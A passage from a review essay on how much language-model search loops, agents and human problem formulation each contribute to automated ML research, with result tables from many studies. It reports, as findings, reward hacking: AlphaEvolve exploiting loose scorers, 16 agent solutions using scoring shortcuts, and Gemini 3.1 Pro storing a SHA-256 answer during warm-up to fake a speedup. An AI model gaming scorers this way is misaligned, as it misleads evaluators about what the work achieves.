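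| Automated search in the old formulation | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.0002 |
| Same methods in the new formulation | 0.3521 | 0.3482 | 0.0039 |

The second gain is roughly twenty times the first. No program in the old setup could have achieved it, because the scorer accepted only three coefficients. People helped here by widening the search space, whereas in RegNet they helped by narrowing it.

But this is close to an ideal case for the argument. Multiplying $f$ by a positive number doesn't change $A(f)$, so the old space had only two free dimensions. Almost any competent optimizer should find its minimum, so a tie between methods was nearly guaranteed. The autocorrelation and overlap problems let a program use a step function with any number of steps, and the methods' results differed on those problems.

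On three other problems, Gideoni and colleagues instead made the search space smaller. When they capped each circle's radius at 0.1 in the circle-packing problem, the radii summed to 2.514 for all three methods, down from about 2.636. Limiting the step functions to ten steps also worsened the results and made the methods equal or nearly equal. These tests confirm that a tight enough formulation determines the result, but they don't measure how often the formulations mathematicians actually use are that tight.

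### Hints and scorers

People also shape a search through the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known total and suggestions such as placing circles at the corners and using a particular optimization library. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a bare description of the task. ShinkaEvolve reached its best packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three without them.

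Six runs are very few. If four of them were going to succeed whatever the prompt, there would be a one in five chance that all three runs with hints were among those four. The same hints lowered the baselines' results, to 2.626 for independent samples and 2.621 for conditioned ones. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make. But independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 samples when it was given a function that computes the largest possible radii for any set of centers. It is therefore easy to mistake the effect of a better prompt for the effect of a better search algorithm.

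Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, and also found that the results depended on the people using it. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but experts in the problem's field always got much better results than non-experts. Insightful advice in the prompt almost always helped. The design of the scorer mattered too. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the touching pairs gives no credit for a near miss, so the team scored the distances instead, and the search succeeded sooner. When a scorer was loose, AlphaEvolve exploited it instead of solving the problem.

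In the most striking example from Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve improved its result after being given one fact. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that through every point of the grid there runs a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set small. For a $q$-by-$q$ grid with $q$ the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve without hints found sets that leave out on the order of $q \log q$ points. Georgiev and colleagues then reran it after mentioning that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible. It immediately found sets that leave out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and later found sets that match the known result. Ignoring constant factors, for $q = 101^2$ this is an increase from about 94,000 points left out to about 1,030,000.

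The hint changed neither the search space nor the algorithm. The first run could also have found the better sets, but it did not. Knowing where to look and when to keep looking is therefore a third human contribution, which Gideoni and colleagues omit when they write that "the search space matters far more than the exact search algorithm". Georgiev and colleagues drew on experience and ran no sampling baseline, so their account provides little evidence about the value of evolution itself.

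Setup can take more than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

### Where evolution did better

Novikov and colleagues tested a version of their system without evolution, giving the language model the same initial program every time. Averaged over three runs, it did worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. Lange and colleagues found the same for circle packing. These results only partly conflict with those of Gideoni and colleagues, whose independent samples also fell short on circle packing. The baselines in the first two studies were also weaker than Gideoni and colleagues' in one respect, because they had to start from the same crude program each time and couldn't begin from a fresh idea.

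Evolution did better in several later studies. The best controlled is *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which studies programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals from the same model. Evolution kept improving until the end of the run, while prompting alone gained little after the first proposals.

*M⋆* (2026) evolves memory programs for AI agents. The best of five programs written in a single attempt scored 0.297, while 20 rounds of evolution reached 0.459. The budgets were unequal, but sampling more programs without evolution would probably not have reached 0.459. The five programs averaged 0.227 with a standard deviation of 0.061. If scores were normally distributed, only about one program in 14,000 would reach 0.459, though five samples are too few to estimate such a rare outcome reliably.

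*GEAR* (2026) compared three versions of a genetic search with the original loop on Karpathy's autoresearch task. The original loop always builds on the current best script. All three versions overtook it within 100 experiments, but each was run only once, and a comparison with a greedy search doesn't show whether they would beat random sampling. *CodeEvolve* (2025) likewise compares evolutionary systems with each other. It beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems with matched budgets, so pipeline design can make some difference.

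The measured difference between search strategies depends on how researchers count search effort. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary strategies on five tasks with many combinations of restarts and iterations. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one start was best with forty. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues against counting proposals, because a prompt full of earlier programs costs more than a short one. It compares strategies with independent sampling at equal token cost (tokens are the units of text that users pay for). A fivefold headline gain and the ranking it had produced both disappeared when the study reran candidate programs to check them. The habit that Lindauer and Hutter criticized in architecture search has also carried over to code evolution. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026)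 cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which was compared with random search at an equal budget.

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate evolution into reusing earlier programs, selecting them by score, and adding refinements such as islands and novelty filters. There is good evidence that reuse helps. Conditioned sampling, which reuses programs without selecting on score, did far better than independent sampling in the Kaggle competitions. The evidence for elaborate refinements is much weaker. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a simple method that changes only the program, not the model, and outperforms repeated sampling.

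### Simple loops in proof search

Mathematical proof offers a test with larger budgets and a scorer that is very hard to fool. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents open problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their full agent combined an evolutionary database in the style of AlphaEvolve with AlphaProof, a specialized theorem prover. It solved 9 of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

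They then ran a basic agent on those nine problems. It runs independent copies of a loop in which a language model revises its proof whenever Lean reports an error, and it solved all nine. The full agent cost between a half and a fifth as much on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others. The comparison favored the full agent because it included only problems that agent had already solved. They did not run the basic agent on the other 344, some of which it might have solved.

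Even here, people had not finished formulating two of the problems when the search began. The original wording of both referred to a set's "density", and the Lean versions used natural density. The full agent found proofs for those versions, and people realized that one question should have specified lower density and the other upper density. The agent solved the corrected versions too.

### What a random sample from a language model contains

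In architecture search, a random baseline usually gives every option the same probability, so the share $p$ of good candidates depends on the space alone. A language model gives some programs far higher probability than others. For a model $M$ with a given prompt, the share becomes

$$p_M = \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{good programs}} P_M(x \mid \text{prompt})$$

and this depends on everything the model learned in training. Good programs can be vanishingly rare among all possible programs and still be common among the model's outputs. When Real, Liang and colleagues drew programs without such a model, one in ten million beat a simple linear learner. A language model has seen standard optimization methods in its training data and can write one into its very first attempt. Each sample in the mathematical tests could then run for up to five minutes, so that even a "random" draw contained a search of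 its own.

The success of independent sampling shows that the outer loop added little to what the model already supplied, but not that the human-designed space explains the success. Finding out how much the formulation or the model contributed requires changing that component, as was done with the formulation of the uncertainty inequality.

Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with a strong one. On an easy autocorrelation problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to beat the published bound but cost less overall. On Nikodym sets, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Tsoukalas and colleagues found a sharper difference when they replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with each of two smaller models, keeping the same nine Erdős problems, Lean checker and basic loop. Neither smaller model solved any of the problems. The comparison exaggerates the contrast, because an agent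 built on the larger model had already solved all nine. Still, the larger model had solved them even without the evolutionary machinery.

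## Language models that build their own search space

In code evolution, people define much of the search space when they formulate the problem. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to narrow a space whose candidates people had already listed. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* describes AgentNAS, a system in which a language model writes the candidates for a new task itself and an ordinary search algorithm then looks for the best combination.

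### From one network to a space of networks

In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the design work. A run has three phases:

1. The model inspects the data by running code, then proposes up to eight networks at a time, each with a training recipe. The system trains them for 30% of the planned time and returns the scores, which the model uses to plan the next batch. After at most 160 networks, the system trains the best eight in full and keeps the one with the best validation score.
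2. The model divides this first network into slots, typically one per stage, and writes several alternative modules for each. It also places slots between the stages, which do nothing by default but can hold an extra operation. One more slot scales the learning rate.
3. Regularized evolution searches the combinations, again with at most 160 networks.

The instructions ask the model for 10 to 20 slots with 4 to 8 alternatives each, so the number of combinations ranges from

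$$4^{10} \approx 10^{6} \quad \text{to} \quad 8^{20} \approx 10^{18}$$

The upper end is about the size of the DARTS space for images. Using the model to write the slots cost about \$2 per task. A whole run cost \$58 on average, mostly for GPUs.

### What the search added to the first network

AgentNAS ran on 17 tasks, with data including photographs, heart signals, DNA and fluid flow. On 11 of them it beat all the published results in the comparison, some of which came from networks that specialists had designed for the task. But the first network alone beat them on 10. The slots and the search added only one more win, on heart signals, with an error score of 0.27 against 0.28 for the specialists' network.

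On seven of the tasks, the model wasn't told the subject. It received the name TASK_X, the shapes of the inputs and outputs, the loss, and whether a higher or lower score was better. It correctly guessed the subject of only one task from the data, which was predicting the outcome of chess games. AgentNAS won three of these seven tasks and eight of the ten whose subject was given. The two groups come from different benchmarks with different competitors, so the gap doesn't measure how hiding the subject affected performance.

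The search gained most on Spherical, a set of photographs projected onto a sphere, where it reduced the error from 45.08% to 38.71%. It gained nothing on fluid flow (Darcy Flow) or DNA (DeepSEA). These are single runs, and the one on Spherical was lucky. On six tasks, AgentNAS's developers repeated the whole pipeline ten times, with these average results (lower is better):

| Task | Best published | First network | After search |
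|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical, error (%) | 48.23 | 47.42 | 45.21 |
| CIFARTile (counting the classes in four tiled photos), error (%) | 7.72 | 10.34 | 9.09 |
| Chesseract (chess outcomes), error (%) | 31.17 | 36.59 | 34.59 |
| NinaPro (hand gestures from muscle signals), error (%) | 6.37 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| Language (which language a word is from), error (%) | 2.08 | 1.64 | 2.10 |
| Darcy Flow, relative error × 1,000 | 8 | 5.73 | 6.57 |

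The average gain on Spherical is about a third of the gain in the single run. Search helped significantly on Spherical, CIFARTile and Chesseract, but it didn't change whether AgentNAS beat the published record on those tasks. On Language, search turned a lead into a tie.

The last column leaves out the first network even when the search failed to beat it, so the search looks somewhat worse than it would in use. Someone could avoid the loss by keeping the better of the two networks, provided the validation scores could identify it. On NinaPro and Language, the validation scores were misleading, because the search improved the median validation error but worsened the average test error.

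### The starting point and the recipe

AgentNAS supplies both a first network and a search space around it. To separate the effects of the two, its developers replaced the first network with a published one, either ResNet-18 or a wide variant of ResNet, and had the language model build slots around it. They compared the result with a search that started from the same networks in einspace, the grammar-based space designed by people. The figures are test errors in percent.

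| Task | Published network, no search | Search in einspace, 500 networks | Search in the model's slots, 160 networks | Model's own first network, 160 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 71.65 | 66.37 | 53.51 | 45.08 |
| CIFARTile | 52.87 | 39.35 | 21.99 | 11.20 |
| Chesseract | 40.65 | 39.69 | 40.19 | 33.84 |
| Language | 7.40 | 3.16 | 3.35 | 0.85 |
| NinaPro | 7.13 | 6.37 | 6.68 | 8.35 |

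With a third as many evaluations, the machine-built space did much better than einspace on two tasks and slightly worse on three. On the sixth task, Darcy Flow, the published network was too large for the GPU. So a language model can write a space that competes with one designed by experts. The model's own first network did even better on every task except NinaPro, which suggests that the model helped more by providing a good starting point than by writing the space.

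The model also chose the training recipe, which accounts for part of the lead over einspace. When AgentNAS's finished networks were trained with einspace's recipe, they still beat einspace on four of six tasks. On Spherical, though, their error rose from 38.71% to 58.83%, against 66.37% for einspace. If the architecture is counted first, it accounts for 7.5 points of the lead on Spherical and the recipe for 20. On CIFARTile, the architecture accounts for 19 points and the recipe for about 10.

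The opposite test kept the model's first network for Spherical and let the model tune only the recipe. The error fell by about 9 points, from 77.32% to 68.41%. The recipes in the two tests differ, but the results suggest that a good recipe helped more on a good architecture.

### Random search in a machine-made space

The three-to-three tie between random search and regularized evolution, mentioned earlier, comes from the runs below. All of them started from the same first networks and used the same recipes:

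| Task | First network | Random search | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical, error (%) | 45.08 | 43.96 | 38.71 |
| CIFARTile, error (%) | 11.20 | 11.28 | 8.48 |
| Chesseract, error (%) | 33.84 | 33.51 | 31.39 |
| NinaPro, error (%) | 8.35 | 7.28 | 8.04 |
| Language, error (%) | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Darcy Flow, relative error × 1,000 | 5 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

Evolution's wins were larger, between 2 and 5 points, and came on the three tasks where search helped reliably. With one run each, this is weak evidence that evolution was better on those tasks, and even weaker evidence that the two methods are equal.

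The space made a much bigger difference, but most of that difference was already present in the network that the slots surround. On CIFARTile, random search reached an error of 11.28% in the slots after 160 networks, compared with 69.10% in einspace after 1,000. The surrounded network already had an error of 11.20%, so random search did not improve on it.

A search space written by a model can be too narrow, just like one written by people. For Darcy Flow, three Claude models all proposed the same family of networks, which process the input as a mixture of waves. In Sonnet's slots, every alternative for the central layers mixed the channels in the same way, so the search had no real choice among them. Opus 4.6 included a lighter alternative that treats each channel separately. The search selected it, and the Opus space was the only one where the search improved on the first network.

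Weaker models could design networks but couldn't always design search spaces. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, produced a better first network for Spherical than Sonnet did. But its slots for Language contained defective modules, and the search there ended with an error of 52.88%, up from 2.44%. The slots that Haiku 4.5 wrote around its best Darcy Flow network repeatedly failed the system's checks. A search space is harder to design than a single network because its many parts must work in any combination.

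The case for handing over to a search algorithm is that the language models' designs soon stopped improving. When AgentNAS's developers extended the design phase beyond 160 networks, progress soon stopped. Switching to search gave a better network for the same total budget on several combinations of task and model. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a task adapted from Karpathy's autoresearch, where a single agent improved the script early and then quickly plateaued.

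### Agents against classical tuning

Ferreira and colleagues tested the division of labor more directly on autoresearch. Their fixed search space consists of all 14 settings that the training script defines in capital letters at the top. A program collected the names of these settings, but Karpathy had already decided which ones to put there.

Two of the classical methods did well in this space. TPE models where good and bad settings lie, and CMA-ES samples settings from a bell-shaped distribution that it shifts toward the ones that work. The hybrid, Centaur, runs CMA-ES, but on 30% of trials it gives CMA-ES's internal estimates to a language model, which may override the next proposal. Each method had three runs and 24 hours of GPU time, enough for roughly 300 five-minute trials. Scores are in bits per byte (lower is better).

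| Method | Could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting script | | 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | all training code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Opus 4.6 | all training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
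| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

Inside the fixed space, the Qwen agent stayed close to settings it had already tried and did worse than random search, even though more than half of the random trials ran out of memory. Letting the same model edit the code helped it a great deal. A much smaller Qwen model gained nothing from editing the code, so the wider space was useful only to a model that could search it effectively.

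Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows but does not close the gap to classical methods. With Opus 4.6, the remaining gap to TPE is 0.0002, but repeated runs of either method vary by ten times as much, so three runs of each are too few to tell which is better. Ferreira and colleagues also used their strongest models only in the code-editing and hybrid roles, so the poor results for pure agents inside the fixed space come from smaller models.

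The hybrid's lead is better supported but harder to explain. In one run, the language model chose 32% of the trials and found 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more productive than those of CMA-ES. It did supply knowledge that CMA-ES lacks. In one trial, it switched the network to an attention pattern that needs less computation and rounded the batch sizes to powers of two, which suit the hardware. Runs of the hybrid with Qwen also varied much less than runs of CMA-ES alone. However, when Qwen chose 80% of the trials, the score worsened, returning to 0.9902.

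### Newer models and smaller budgets

In other tests in fixed spaces, however, agents have outperformed standard search methods. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan et al., 2026) took 30 tasks from published research code and gave each method five trials after a baseline run. Scores were scaled so that 0 equals the baseline and 1 the reference result from the original work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.31, compared with −0.03 for random search and −0.11 for TPE.

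The small trial budget explains much of the apparent conflict. After five trials, TPE has almost nothing to learn from, while a language model already has general knowledge of what tends to work. The scoring also favors the agents, because Huai and colleagues count the last trial instead of the best one, so their random search amounts to random sampling.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) puts a newer language model in charge of a classical optimizer. The agent, Sara, can get predictions and suggestions from a statistical model, change the limits of the search, and overrule any proposal. With Opus 4.8, Sara matched Ax, a well-tuned classical system, on most test functions that came without a description. On simulated chemical reactions that came with a description, it started well and kept improving. On one reaction,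 it ended 0.3 points of yield short of the optimum, compared with 7.4 for Ax and 39 for LLAMBO, which has a language model propose settings without a statistical model.

Centaur did badly in these tests, so its success on autoresearch may not carry over to other problems. Dividing the work between an agent and a statistical model still helped. When Brunzema and colleagues removed the statistical model, the same agent did clearly worse on random functions with 12 and 16 inputs. The agent recovered on some textbook functions because it recognized them from its training data, even though the researchers had moved the optimum and renamed the inputs.

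Sara wasn't tested on autoresearch and can't search over code edits. *AutoScientists* (2026) offers a closer comparison. In it, a team of Claude Sonnet agents improved the autoresearch script from 0.9948 to 0.9777. Ferreira and colleagues started from a different score, so the final scores aren't directly comparable. More than half of the agents' gain came from halving the batch size, one of the 14 settings in the fixed space. The agents also changed details outside that space, such as the number of steps in a calculation inside the optimizer, but each of those changes brought a much smaller gain.

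### Ten thousand experiments

In Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, the evidence points to a larger role for agents. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent 27 days on 10,469 experiments in detecting collisions in dashcam video. Li's space lists 6 pretrained networks for extracting features from the video, 5 designs for combining those features over time, 4 ways of pooling them, 3 losses and 300 combinations of training settings:

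$$6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 300 = 108{,}000$$

Several continuous settings come on top of that. Li grouped 838 of the later experiments by feature extractor and time design and computed

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}}$$

The result was 0.94, and Li concludes from this that the agents were searching over architectures, not just tuning settings. When all groups counted equally, with ten experiments from each, the result fell to 0.50.

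Neither figure measures what the agents contributed. A large $\eta^2$ means that architectures in the sample differ a lot in quality, which can happen however somebody picked them. Li's own check on a second dataset makes the point, since architecture explained 75% of the variation among 31 configurations drawn at random, with no agent involved. Most of the effect on the first dataset also came down to one choice from a list of six, the feature extractor V-JEPA 2, which had learned from video while its rivals had learned from still images. The agents took about ten days to propose it. If the list was the same throughout, ten random draws would have included it with a probability of

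$$1 - (5/6)^{10} \approx 0.84$$

Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents had reached an average precision of 0.985 and random search 0.965, where 1 is perfect. But Li started the agents' count only after the last of four serious bugs was fixed, when they had already run about 7,500 experiments, while random search started from scratch.

Shuffling the agents' own later experiments gives a more informative comparison. In random order, the best of the first 50 averaged 0.988, slightly better than in the order the agents chose. The agents' ordering brought no benefit, so any value they added during this period came from which configurations they chose to try.

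Li's findings conflict little with those of Ferreira and colleagues, who asked which method finds the best values in a given space, while Li asked which kind of choice mattered most in another. The two studies also distinguish settings from architecture differently. Ferreira and colleagues include the network's depth and its attention pattern among their 14 hyperparameters, but most work on architecture search would count both as architecture.

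Li's agents went outside their initial search space once. They proposed joining the features of three extractors and tried more than 50 versions of this design, the best of which ranked tenth.

### What people still supplied

*Remember, Don't Re-read* (Jabbarvaziri, 2026) distinguishes code-editing agents from older automated methods by their ability to change the search space itself. In all these studies, the agents could change the range of candidates for a task that people had set. The instructions for autoresearch in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) allow the agent to edit one file. It may not change the data, the tokenizer (which splits text into units), the five-minute limit or the scoring function, and it may not install new software.

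People set similar limits for AgentNAS. They chose the datasets, losses and scores, and allowed three optimizers, five learning-rate schedules and three kinds of data augmentation. They also had to decide how finely the model should divide a network. In an early trial, giving every operation its own slot produced up to $10^{90}$ combinations. They then added a step that first groups small operations into modules. When they tested the search without this step on two tasks, it made the network worse on both.

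People also had to make sure the score measured the right thing. In Li's project, the system repaired most crashes by itself, but it missed bugs that raised no error message. For much of the project, it scored experiments on the wrong split of the data and ignored the agents' choice of loss. As people fixed four such bugs, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925.

A short description of the task could improve results more than the search did. AgentNAS's developers reran four of the blind tasks and told the model what the data was. On MultNIST, where the answer is the last digit of the product of three handwritten digits, the error fell from 3.53% to 1.03%. The search phase had improved the result by 0.01 points. On AddNIST, which uses a sum, the error fell from 2.42% to 0.88%. Unlike the blind results, both new results beat the best published ones. The description made almost no difference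 on the task of identifying authors from short passages. On chess, the error rose by 4 points. This is within the normal variation between two runs, but the model also explored the data less after being told the subject.

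## What research agents do with a problem they are given

Newer evaluations let a research agent write any code and use any published method, but people still choose the data, the scoring method and the budget. On several such problems, the best agents of 2026 match or beat human experts, almost entirely by using known methods.

### Taste without coding

A good score on a research task can come from good experiments or from good programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. It defines research taste as skill at picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Its benchmark supplies the problem, so it measures only the last two skills, which make up experimental taste.

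The model under test plays a Researcher, which describes experiments in words and never sees the code. A second agent, the Coder, runs on Claude Opus 4.8 in every trial. One round has four steps:

1. The Researcher describes an experiment. A monitoring model rejects the description if it contains code or leaves research decisions to the Coder.
2. The Coder writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful Nvidia GPU), and scores any resulting submission on validation data and on hidden test data.
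3. A second monitor rejects the Coder's report if it contains test scores or research advice.
4. The Researcher reads the report and the validation score, then plans the next experiment.

A run ends after 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of wall-clock time, and the hidden test score determines the result. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs as one ordinary agent, it performed about as well as it had through the Coder, so splitting the jobs doesn't seem to hurt models' performance.

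The eight tasks cover work such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models, predicting human preferences and defending a model against adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret, but they published another that they did not use. In it, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, from German to Zulu, and may rank documents with any public model. People fixed the network, the training program except for ten settings, and the permitted edits, which include deleting words but not translating them. The number of possible selections is enormous, but the problem is about as specific as one in an architecture search benchmark.

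For comparison, 24 human experts directed the same Coder with the same budgets, at least two per task. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the literature, and none were allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

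### The compute multiplier

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. If $s$ is that score and $C(s)$ the GPU time a run needed to reach it, the model's compute multiplier is

$$\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The benchmark takes a geometric mean over six runs per task and then over tasks, so being twice as fast on one task and half as fast on another averages out to 1. For models far from the expert level, it chains comparisons through GPT-4 or Opus 5.0. Because the result is in units of compute, forecasters can use it directly in models of AI progress.

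A separate measure, the performance multiplier, scores solutions regardless of speed, with 0 for a naive solution and 1 for the expert's final score. The table shows some of the 20 models in the main comparison, with 95% intervals for the compute multiplier.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
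| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.27–0.95 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ between tasks by orders of magnitude. The comparison favors the humans in one way, because it compares a model's average run with the best of about three experts. A run with Opus 5.5 cost \$282 on average, compared with \$9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary.

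Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

These two trends can both be right because progress slows down during a run. Late in a run, even a small improvement takes a lot of extra compute, so a model that is slightly ahead of the expert can reach the expert's final score much sooner. In the table, the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold from o1 to GPT-5, and the compute multiplier rose 1.7-fold. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose only 1.5-fold, but the compute multiplier rose 4.6-fold. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from models reaching the stage where scores improve slowly. The reduction in compute is real either way, but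 a doubling every three months doesn't mean that results become twice as good.

### How models and experts work

Older models such as o1 often found one workable solution and then only tuned its settings. Newer models keep improving their solutions for longer. 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved their chosen submission after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

The experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The experts proposed about 49 experiments per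 run, twice as many as the leading models.

More thinking between experiments may help agents. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It began to predict results and list conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18.

In the experiment most relevant to the role of people, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data, the scores and the scoring formula for four of the tasks, leaving only a description of the goal. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts in the baseline still had their scores, so the figures don't show how models and people would compare if both worked without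 them.

Without a human-written scorer, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often picked public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. On these tasks, having a human-written scorer helped about as much as doubling the compute, and Opus 5.0, the newer model, was better at building a substitute.

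### None of 540 submissions was an invention

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how new the solutions were. They took 30 final submissions from each of 18 models, spread across good, middling and bad runs, and had Claude Fable 5.0 search the web for precedents. It sorted the submissions into four classes:

- **Tuned:** the solution follows an existing recipe or an obvious standard approach, perhaps with adjusted settings.
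- **Composed:** it combines published components in a way that does not appear in the literature, using each one essentially as published.
- **Modified:** it changes the structure of at least one borrowed component.
- **Invented:** at least one structural component does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions was Invented. Fable 5.0 also found no inventions among about 1,600 further experiments from the best tenth of runs, including experiments that failed. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 for any earlier model. Most submissions were Tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5, and Composed in the better runs above that. This doesn't show that combining caused the better scores, because newer models both score higher and combine more.

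The same labeling put 20% of the experts' submissions in Tuned, 72% in Composed and 8% in Modified, so none of them was an invention either. This makes the absence of inventions among the models' submissions less damning, but the human sample is small. Even if one in twenty human submissions were an invention, a sample of two dozen would contain none about 29% of the time. The models made 540 submissions without an invention, which puts their rate below about 0.6% if the labels are right.

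These definitions also set a very high bar. Lion, an optimizer found by a search over whole programs, changed how an existing kind of optimizer stores momentum, so it would probably count as Modified, as would squared ReLU.

### Engineering gains and scoring loopholes

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a wider range of problems. It tested seven models on 36 tasks in developing models, speeding up software, solving puzzles and writing GPU code. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor starting solution, an expert's reference solution and an automatic scorer. The agents had 2 to 12 hours per run and three runs per task, for 756 runs in all.

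Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 on average scores, but counting only each model's best of three runs cut it by about half, to 0.122. The weaker models could find competitive solutions but did so less reliably. Repeated sampling is also effective in code evolution.

But the agents did more than resample. Li and colleagues interrupted runs near the midpoint and restarted the agent with the same solution but no notes or memory. For six of the seven models, the next solution was worse on average than the one from an agent that kept its memory. The benefit of memory ranged from 0.036 points for Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Past experience could also mislead an agent, for example by keeping it committed to a mistaken early conclusion.

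To judge novelty, Li and colleagues took the best of three solutions for each model and task, 252 in total. Opus 4.8 sorted these into eight categories, and people then reviewed every solution it labeled novel.

| Kind of solution | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks several known techniques on a standard approach | 111 | 44.0% |
| Exploits a shortcut in the scoring | 16 | 6.3% |
| Novel approach | 3 | 1.2% |

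Most of the remaining solutions were other kinds of ordinary engineering. The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, none of which was the top model. Each solution used familiar components but looked at the task in a new way. GLM joined two known constructions to build a circuit that compares numbers without spare bits. Kimi treated predicting the next frame of a video as estimating how the picture moves, then correcting the errors. LongCat identified a few bits in a network's normalization layers as a bottleneck for the whole network.

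People reviewed only the candidates that Opus 4.8 had labeled novel, so they could remove false positives but couldn't recover novel solutions it had missed, and the true number may be somewhat higher than three. Even so, an agent that left the standard approach was much more likely to have found a loophole than a new method. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a function that computes a digital fingerprint of data. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62, although the function ran no faster.

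Large legitimate gains didn't require novelty either. On one task, a reminder to consider a bigger structural change led an agent to switch from Python to C, a well-known way to make a program faster, and the score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

### Agents against human ideas

The most direct comparison of human and machine ideas comes from an AI safety study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults of language models, one at a time. One is sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false belief. For each fault, five agents read a survey of the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

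The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, it takes the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

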